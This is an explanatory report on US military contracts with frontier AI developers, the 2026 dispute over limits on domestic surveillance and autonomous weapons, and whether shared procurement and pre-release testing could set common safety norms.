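# Whether cooperation among AI developers on military applications can set safety norms

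## Military work by AI companies and what a shared safety norm would be

Since July 2025 the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) has been buying general-purpose AI models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All four are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable models of this kind. They compete for the same customers and sell the department similar products. Each could test its models more strictly or refuse dangerous uses of them, but each has reason to fear losing business to a rival if it does. Some people therefore look to the department as a place where the companies might agree on safety rules that none of them would keep alone, since all four already work under its security rules and in front of its testers.

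Whether AI developers can set safety norms for military work by cooperating depends partly on what counts as a norm. Here, a safety norm is a standard that most developers follow and expect each other to follow, whether or not a law requires it. The expectation matters as much as the conduct. If four companies accept the same contract clause because the buyer insists on it, they behave alike without necessarily expecting anything of each other, and they may stop when the buyer changes its mind.

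### Use limits and development norms

Some rules are use limits, which restrict what a customer may do with a model, such as "no mass surveillance of citizens". Companies usually call them "red lines". According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Anthropic held to that limit and to one against fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon rejected both on February 27, 2026. The Pentagon prefers contracts that allow any lawful use, under which the company cannot prohibit anything the law permits.

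A development norm governs how a company builds, tests, secures and releases a model, whoever ends up using it. Government testing before release comes closest to a working example. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body in the Commerce Department, evaluate their models before the public gets them. Anthropic and OpenAI have had similar agreements since 2024 and have renegotiated them. Five competitors now accept the same kind of check, but each made its own deal with the government, and it is unclear whether any would object if another dropped out.

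A company's rules on how its models may be used are separate from its rules on how they are built and tested, so a company that refuses all surveillance work may still test its models badly. Much of the argument for military cooperation assumes that companies that agree on what the Pentagon may not do with a model will go on to agree on how to build one. This is at least imaginable for autonomous weapons. Shoker, in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects to fully autonomous weapons largely because today's models are not reliable enough, and might support them in some cases later. A limit based on reliability requires a way to measure it, and a measure that all the companies accepted would be a development norm. The limit on surveillance offers no such path, because a more reliable model would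 be better at surveillance.

### Who would be agreeing with whom

"Cooperation" covers at least three arrangements here, and evidence about one of them does not carry over to the others.

The four companies could agree among themselves, without the military's participation, not to sell models for domestic surveillance, and each could then insist on that term. This creates a legal problem, because an agreement among competitors to deal with a customer only on set terms is a group boycott.

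Rivals can also cooperate through the military, their common customer. The Pentagon might convene them, pass a lesson from one to the rest, or require the same tests of everybody. President Trump ordered roughly similar measures in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5. He told defence and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include shared threat intelligence and joint exercises in attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. He also asked for standard methods of testing AI for national security use. These measures concern how AI is developed, and the memorandum leaves companies very little say in how agencies use it.

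Finally, states can agree with each other. In November 2023 the State Department issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 58 states had endorsed a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons, in a forum that works by consensus. Companies are not parties to either process, so what states agree to there affects a developer only through its own government's laws and purchasing rules.

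### The July 2025 contracts

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced the four awards on July 14, 2025. Each has a ceiling of $200 million, which is the most the Pentagon may spend, not a sum it has promised (CDAO, 2025). The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a task with many steps instead of answering one question at a time. OpenAI had received its award a month earlier. DefenseScoop described it as a prototype "other transaction agreement", a type of contract exempt from most ordinary procurement rules, with the work due to finish in July 2026.

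Albon (2025) reports in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not name the missions, but had earlier mentioned intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection. An older announcement carried by the 315th Airlift Wing, an Air Force Reserve unit, gives a broader list of 15 planned uses of generative AI, from command and control to software development.

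*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) disclosed much more in September 2026. It drew on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted, which the news site The Intercept had sued to obtain. The companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Those prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now running on the Pentagon's classified networks. All four agreements also provide for sharing information in both directions, so the companies were doing much more than selling software licences.

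The work included safety exercises in which the companies would forecast the risks of their own coming models, so that the Pentagon would not face "strategic surprise", according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, an extract from Biddle's report. Built In's *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* reported at the time that Anthropic had described its role in similar terms, saying it would look for ways adversaries might misuse AI and exchange technical insights to support responsible adoption. This is cooperation on risk, but each of the four companies cooperates separately with the Pentagon, so Anthropic can brief the Pentagon on a hazard without Google hearing of it. For a norm to result, the Pentagon would have to pass the lesson on to the other companies or bring them all together.

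Some military staff use large language models through a general workspace run by the Army, and others through existing data platforms such as the Maven Smart System, a tool for intelligence and targeting. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June 2026 that Claude and ChatGPT can sift large amounts of data and help troops pick out likely targets in conflicts such as the war in Iran. Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation there. The practice drew scrutiny after US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their records labelled as a military facility. The reported cause was out-of-date data, and NOTUS did not trace the mistake to a model. Still, the case shows that language models are used at the stage before a strike, when people choose targets from lists and labelled records.

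### Classified networks, cloud and device

A classified network is a computer network for secret material, separate from the public internet and open only to people with a security clearance. This separation limits what a developer can know about how its model is used. For ordinary customers, a developer's safety stack consists of training that makes the model refuse some requests, classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, and monitoring for patterns of misuse. A model keeps its refusal training on a classified network, but the developer can monitor its use there only if the contract provides for it and the developer has cleared staff to do it.

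Control over a model also depends on where it runs. In a cloud deployment, users send requests to a model on servers in a data centre, and whoever operates the servers can update the model, add a filter or cut off access. In an on-device deployment (the military term is "edge"), the customer holds a copy on its own hardware, such as a laptop, vehicle or drone, and can run it without a connection. The developer then cannot see how the model is used or withdraw it. Models with freely downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, raise the same problem. Shoker cited a Pentagon trial of drone swarms that used OpenAI's open models. OpenAI answered that the trial would have to comply with its usage policy, but a company has few ways to check this on someone else's machine.

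The government wants this kind of independence from its suppliers even for models that run in the cloud. Under the June 2026 memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company is able to block the use of an AI system on which military missions depend, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Under that policy, a developer could not enforce a use limit by switching the model off. On a strict reading, a new filter that blocked some military requests would also need the government's approval.

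### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon had rules on autonomous weapons long before it bought language models. The Department of Defense's current directive, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 version. It is an internal policy that binds the department's staff and commanders. The department can change it without a vote in Congress but must notify the defence committees within 30 days.

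The directive classifies weapons by what the human operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if a supervisor can stop it. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so a weapon that searches for any tank of that model is selecting its own targets.

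Designers of both kinds must let the people who command and operate them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. The Congressional Research Service explained that this phrase calls for human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not for manual control of it. It does not require a human to approve every strike, though people often think it does. The Service also explained that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. A commander might, for example, confirm that a stretch of sea holds only enemy warships, then release a weapon that will find and strike one of them within the hour. No person would have chosen which ship to strike, but on the American reading the commander could well have exercised appropriate judgment.

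The directive mostly adds procedure. Weapons must go through realistic testing, and most autonomous ones also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt from that review, such as supervised weapons that protect a manned base or ship against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need. Outsiders can't easily tell how the Pentagon applies these rules. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) called the department "largely unforthcoming" on the point.

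The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lasted because it is loose. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, observed that the 2023 revision left it untouched and that it has been central to the American position at the United Nations. US officials defend "appropriate" as a flexible term, since the right amount of judgment differs between a missile defence battery and a raid in a city. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision had missed a chance to clear up the ambiguity. This looseness is a serious problem for anyone hoping to build a norm on the phrase, because a company that wants a person to approve each target and a commander who wants a weapon that needs no such approval could both sign up to it while agreeing only on the words. The Pentagon's own account of the policy is also inconsistent. An official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has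 always been in the loop", although the directive defines and permits weapons that engage without one.

The directive exempts cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon system. A language model that ranks possible targets for a human planner is probably not a weapon system, so the directive, which is the main military rule on autonomy, may not cover the main military use of these companies' products. A House bill would extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, one analyst called this a "big change". *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating targeting software as a weapon system in its own right.

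Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September 2026 with no public report of a new version. Also in June, a Senate committee approved a bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and partly define it. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, systems would need human supervision, a way to intervene or stop them, and records of how they selected targets.

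### The main positions

The Trump administration holds that the law, the chain of command and elected officials set the limits on military AI, and that a supplier should not be able to override them. Anthropic holds that a developer may refuse uses it thinks unsafe or wrong, even if they are lawful. Supporters of cooperation argue that the companies know their models best and that a single large buyer can set the same requirements for all of them. The risk-forecasting clauses in the 2025 contracts are based on the claim that the companies know their models best.

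Others want government rules instead of contract terms. Human Rights Watch wants governments to strengthen the safeguards. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, told NOTUS that Congress could help by writing the human role in decisions about force into law. Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, doubts that the companies have a coherent position to negotiate from, because they keep their military policies vague and change them often to preserve their leaders' options. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the forecasting clauses. Khlaaf argues that a company has a conflict of interest when it reports on the risks of its own products, and that the public would do better to rely on independent assessment.

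## The 2026 dispute over limits in Pentagon contracts

The Pentagon began asking Anthropic to drop its use limits in the autumn of 2025, during talks about whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. It wanted a clause letting the department and its contractors use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out these facts as undisputed.

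On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In the department's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), he gave its acquisition chief 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, and wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the procurement lawyer Tillipman (2026) took this to cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms, because a model that refuses lawful requests also limits lawful use.

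Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, exchanged emails and draft wording from December 4 to March 4. Amodei argued that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind, that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended, and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision. Michael objected to a supplier having a say in operations. He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 4 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy.

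### The February deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would name it a supply-chain risk, which shuts a company's products out of defence systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

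Anthropic refused on February 26. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential. He also explained the two limits, which have different grounds:

- **Mass domestic surveillance.** The government can lawfully buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can assemble those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, at massive scale. Anthropic therefore wanted to prohibit something that was at least partly legal.
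- **Fully autonomous weapons.** Besides the unreliability of today's models, Amodei objected that proper guardrails for such weapons do not exist yet. He accepted partly autonomous ones and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence.

Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had not accepted. If it had accepted, the dispute over a use limit might have led to joint work on a development norm.

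That same evening, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff in a memo that OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* reported that he called the matter "an issue for the whole industry". He also wrote that OpenAI would seek its own deal to put its models on classified networks. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted "all lawful purposes".

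At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies that depended on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

OpenAI announced its agreement that night. It had been negotiating only since Wednesday, according to *A Tale of Three Contracts* by the blogger thezvi. Altman said that the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI's prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and with human responsibility for the use of force. Oddly, the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for requesting these limits. In Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models*, a source familiar with the deal said that its restrictions reflected existing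 law and Pentagon policy and were not meant to create new legal standards. This likely explains why the Pentagon treated the companies differently, since Anthropic's complaint was that existing law allowed too much.

### The amendment and the designation

Critics quickly objected that the agreement left room for mass surveillance, and Altman went back to Michael to rework it. On March 2 he published new wording and admitted that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the two sides had agreed on it but had not yet signed it.

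The Pentagon was also still negotiating with Anthropic. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Anthropic received its formal designation the same day, in two letters dated March 3 that each relied on a different statute, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Michael had justified the designation in a March 2 memo, citing Anthropic's insistence on terms stricter than the law and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

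The letters were narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the designation covered Claude only where they used it as a direct part of a Pentagon contract. He also apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post in which he had dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, which have ruled differently.

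### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Employees of Google and OpenAI had meanwhile published an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". It asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Its central argument was that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in" (Reece, 2026). This strategy could work only while the companies didn't know each other's positions, so the signatories set out to make those positions known. In effect, they were trying to create the mutual expectation that a safety norm needs, though few of them could have had any say over what their companies signed.

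The letter grew quickly. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signatures on February 27. The most reliably dated count from the following weeks is nearly 900, in Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) on March 10. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* gave almost a thousand. Most of the early support came from Google, whose employees accounted for almost 400 of the just over 450 names counted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI staff wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to ask for Anthropic's two limits in Google's own work.

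Dean then joined more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in a court brief supporting Anthropic. They filed it in a personal capacity within hours of Anthropic's lawsuits on March 9, and warned that punishing a leading American AI company would harm the country's scientific and industrial competitiveness. Rivals can share that concern without agreeing on any limits on how AI is used. Nolan also reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, had resigned over its agreement. Kalinowski said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got".

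### What OpenAI's clauses forbid

OpenAI says it has three red lines, which rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, and for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) also reproduced the contract passages meant to secure these red lines. Most of those passages contain exceptions, although the red lines themselves have none.

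The published text first allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes" and then sets limits. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous readers who had consulted a national security lawyer, says these limits do not automatically override that permission.

The clause on weapons bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It prohibits nothing where no rule requires human control. The Pentagon's main rule, Directive 3000.09, permits weapons that engage targets without an operator, so the clause may apply to very few cases. The next sentence requires rigorous testing under the same directive before anyone deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. This is a useful safeguard, but it assumes AI will be used in such systems.

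OpenAI's third red line depends on existing rules in the same way. The contract bars the system from taking over high-stakes decisions only if those decisions already "require approval by a human decisionmaker". If no law or policy required a person to approve a citizen's social credit score, this clause would not stop the system from assigning one.

The February wording on surveillance was no stricter. It required any handling of private information in intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and other authorities, which already bind the Pentagon. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but only "as consistent with these authorities". That seems to allow monitoring within the limits of existing law, which can be loose. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department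 of Defense*, recalled that the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under a provision of FISA. Another clause excluded domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing, and other law permit it. Nothing in the February text clearly forbade a use that law and policy allowed.

The March amendment contains the only part of the published contract where OpenAI may have secured a limit that goes beyond the law. Under the amendment, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The February text had mentioned only "private information", which would have left out location, browsing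 and financial data bought from brokers. Fortune (2026) quoted Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, as saying that the law does not currently prohibit such purchases.

The scope of the limit depends on a few words, starting with "Consistent with applicable laws", which Tillipman reads as leaving interpretation to the Pentagon. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may exempt data on Americans that an agency expects to collect but does not seek. Laperruque cited US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were American, the military would have obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them.

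"Surveillance" is also narrower in law than in ordinary speech. Brad Carson, a former congressman and Pentagon official whom thezvi quoted, imagined a hostile Pentagon lawyer reading the amendment and arguing that surveillance means intercepting communications, as in FISA, so analysing purchased data doesn't count. "Tracking" and "monitoring" are harder to get around, but the lawyer could argue that both imply persistence, so a single search for everyone who had a certain phone on a certain street on a certain day would not qualify as either. Carson still thought the amendment was an improvement if the Pentagon applied it in good faith.

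OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. Laperruque considered this a meaningful restriction, but asked whether those agencies could have another part of the department run searches for them. The amendment added nothing on weapons or automated decisions.

A change in the rules could weaken the clauses further. OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. In the published text, however, the only dated reference is to the directive on autonomous weapons, in the sentence about testing. The clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. The Pentagon can rewrite that policy, and Trump has since ordered it to update the directive. OpenAI may have stronger wording in the unpublished part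 of the contract, but the anonymous critics and the lawyer they consulted considered OpenAI's reading highly unusual.

### The cloud and the safety stack

OpenAI also relies on safeguards beyond the contract's wording. It supplies its models only through the cloud, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, which the contract does not provide. It says that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, including the right to run and update classifiers, and it will have staff with security clearances "in the loop". OpenAI argues that these arrangements protect its red lines better than the usage policies that other developers had relied on.

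The comparison with Anthropic has some merit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's usage policy for defence work was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see what the Pentagon typed into the model. The government version of Claude had a tool that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything. thezvi had written in March, partly from private sources, that this version had classifiers that could refuse requests. The court's account is better evidence because it rests on declarations that the government did not rebut. Anthropic had therefore insisted on firm limits that it could not enforce technically, while OpenAI accepted weaker wording but says it can enforce its limits technically.

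Critics doubt that those means will work. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that a model in a data centre could steer a weapon over a data link, much as a human pilot flies a drone remotely. Cloud-only supply probably excludes weapons that must keep working after they lose their connection, but OpenAI would still need a filter to recognise and refuse use in weapons that stay connected.

Whether OpenAI may apply that filter is unclear. Tillipman asks whether OpenAI's control of the safety stack or the Pentagon's right to all lawful uses prevails if the stack blocks something lawful. No published clause settles this. Hegseth's January memo supports the Pentagon's position, as does Trump's June memorandum, which restricts modifying models. According to thezvi, Anthropic and the Pentagon both believed that an "all lawful use" clause would make it illegal to design a safety stack that refused lawful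 requests. If they were right, the March amendment matters more than its loose wording suggests, because it gives OpenAI a contractual basis for filtering out domestic surveillance. OpenAI has no comparable basis for refusing a lawful autonomous weapon.

Altman's remarks suggest that the arrangement depends on goodwill. He told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions", and said he hoped good models would keep the government working with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". OpenAI also says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke its terms. Tillipman replied that OpenAI could do so only after the misuse, and might not be able to at all. The Washington Post had reported that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

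### Google's terms and the May agreements

In late April, Google made its own agreement to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. The Next Web reported that the company confirmed terms permitting "any lawful government purpose" a day after more than 580 employees signed a letter asking its chief executive to refuse such a deal. Under the reported wording, the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".

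In a contract, "should not" is usually weaker than "shall not". The phrase about human oversight clearly qualifies the limit on weapons and, on one reading, also the limit on surveillance. But Google's clause expressly includes target selection as part of autonomous weapons, and OpenAI's published text does not. The military already uses language models for work close to target selection.

According to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, two further terms deny Google any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions and require it to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Reuters could not verify these terms. If the report is right, Google gave up the control over safeguards that OpenAI's whole defence depends on.

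On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* named SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover "lawful operational use", and the Pentagon published none of their terms. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted conditions similar to OpenAI's. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* said only that the other seven "presumably" had. Neither article established whether any of the other seven had obtained OpenAI's March wording on surveillance.

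### Public positions and signed terms

| Company | Limits stated in public | Terms known or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No mass domestic surveillance; no fully autonomous weapons | Both limits in its existing usage policy for defence work; refused a new contract without them |
| OpenAI | The same two, and no high-stakes automated decisions | All lawful purposes; limits on weapons and decisions only where law or policy already requires a human; no intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
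| Google | None from its leadership during the February dispute | Any lawful government purpose; system "should not be used for" mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate oversight; reportedly no veto |
| xAI (SpaceX) | None during the dispute | All lawful purposes |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection | None during the dispute | Lawful operational use |

Anthropic and OpenAI were therefore the only two of the companies to agree publicly that AI should not carry out mass domestic surveillance or run lethal weapons autonomously. OpenAI wrote that several other frontier developers generally shared its red lines, but did not name them. It also asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every company. It did not coordinate those terms with Anthropic, reportedly because it believed antitrust law prevented the two from consulting each other.

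Nobody outside the negotiations can check most of what the companies signed. OpenAI has not published its full contract, including the clause that gives it control of the safety stack, or any definition of "domestic surveillance". It also has not said what type of contract it signed, and the contract type determines what OpenAI could do about a breach. Google's wording is public only through press reports, and any limits in the contracts of the other companies that signed in May remain secret.

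## The case for setting norms through military cooperation

Even before the February deadline, the Pentagon was trying to put its AI suppliers on common terms. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told investors that the department had signed with all four companies in 2025 "without a lot of specificity". He now wanted them on the same footing, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon says it’s getting its AI providers on ‘the same baseline’*. Supporters of military cooperation would use that leverage to improve safety. If a customer can hold every leading developer to the same terms, it can also hold them to the same safety requirements.

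### The argument from a common buyer

The argument starts from the small number of companies involved. Four developers held the 2025 contracts, and eight companies, some of them mainly suppliers of chips or cloud computing, signed the May 2026 agreements for classified networks. A rule that bound only these companies would still cover much of frontier AI development in the United States.

These companies also share a customer they would be reluctant to lose, the federal government. It also controls research funding, export licences and access to classified work, all of which Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* counted as leverage over AI developers. A company that would ignore a rival's appeal to test more carefully has good reason to listen to the government. If the government makes the same demand of every company, a careful company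 loses no business to a careless one.

Military use makes testing more valuable too. By May 2026, more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel had used GenAI.mil, and they had deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents on it in five months, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. At that scale, a single fault can recur across the whole department, and in a targeting tool it can kill people. Michael worried that an agent might suddenly stop working during military use because of a safeguard its developer built in. "That's a risk I cannot take," he said. He meant that the Pentagon's safeguards must override the companies' own, but his example is also a good argument for testing, because commanders need to know beforehand what will trigger a safeguard.

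Finally, terms can spread from one contract to the next. Once one supplier has accepted a test or a limit and the Pentagon has found it workable, officials can offer the same wording to other suppliers, and those suppliers can cite the precedent when they ask for it. Hegseth's order to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract shows how fast a standard clause can spread, but also that permissive clauses spread as easily as protective ones.

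### OpenAI's request for the same terms

OpenAI made a version of this case when it defended its February contract, writing that it had wanted to "de-escalate things" between the Pentagon and the AI companies. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer and to try to settle with Anthropic, and it told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk. A company that cared only about its lead would probably not have asked for this the day after winning work its rival had lost. A less generous explanation is that OpenAI was under heavy criticism for signing and would have looked less isolated if others had signed too. Either motive could have led to a common set of terms.

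OpenAI most wanted to spread technical protections. It claimed that other developers had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security customers. OpenAI said it had stayed out of classified work until its own safeguards were ready and would not supply a model with its guardrails off. If the Pentagon came to expect every supplier to run a safety stack, that would be a development norm and would also help enforce use limits.

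There is little sign so far that this has happened. Nobody has shown that the other companies that signed in May control their own safety stacks, and Google's reported terms on filters would be nearly the opposite of such control.

OpenAI's March update also announced that the Pentagon planned to convene a working group of leaders from the frontier developers, cloud providers, and the Pentagon's own policy and operational staff. OpenAI said it would take part and expected the group to be "an important forum for ongoing dialogue" on new AI capabilities, privacy and national security. In such a group, the companies would hear each other's positions directly and could come to expect things of each other, which separate contracts do not provide. However, it is unclear whether the group has met or produced anything, or whether it could settle any terms, since OpenAI described it only as a place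 for discussion.

### From contract terms to how models are built

Military contracts could affect development most directly through testing. The testing rule that OpenAI's contract takes from Directive 3000.09 calls for verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it works in the conditions where people will use it. To pass, a developer has to build a model that behaves consistently enough to measure. Civilian customers would probably benefit too, since the companies sell them closely related models.

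In 2025, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that officials should have said they would work closely with each of the four companies to understand how it tests its models and attacks them to find weaknesses. Officials had instead spoken of "risk management practices," which Shanahan called a missed opportunity.

A second route is through developers' staff. A safety researcher with a security clearance might see a model fail on a classified network and work out how to change its training or filters. OpenAI says that such researchers will help to improve its systems over time. The contract papers that Biddle obtained partly support this claim. An amendment dated February 27 lets OpenAI place engineers with the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. The engineers' stated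 job is to help staff install and use the system, which may involve no safety research. The same amendment has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government redacted its text. The released papers for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the comparison is incomplete because The Intercept is still waiting for their contracts covering classified networks.

The information-sharing provisions in the 2025 agreements offer a third route. The Pentagon receives the companies' risk forecasts and can tell each company how current models behave on real missions, which laboratory tests don't fully reproduce. If both sides used the provisions well, the companies would learn about failures they could not otherwise see.

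At least one important piece of information seems not to have reached Anthropic, even though it had one of the four agreements. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. That was the most important thing to know for judging how people were using the model, and Anthropic would have to know about a failure to correct it.

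Officials would still have to pass each lesson on to rival companies. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 provides for similar sharing in cybersecurity. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the Treasury is to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can find and confirm software flaws, decide which to fix first and coordinate the distribution of patches. A similar clearinghouse for failures in the models themselves would help turn four private exchanges into a common practice.

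### Testing before release

Supporters' best example is government testing of new models before public release. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in agreeing to tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

That same week, the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier suggested how companies could extend the practice without a new law. According to a summary by the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, developers would agree to show CAISI any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release, and the government would use that time to identify threats and coordinate a response.

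Trump's June order set up a more secretive version of this arrangement and gave a central part in it to a military agency. The process has four steps:

1. Agencies measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities, such as its skill at breaking into computer systems, against a classified benchmark.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which belongs to the Pentagon, decides whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model".
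3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company receives it.
4. Selected "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure, then get the model ahead of the public.

The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance. It gave officials 60 days to work out a detailed voluntary framework.

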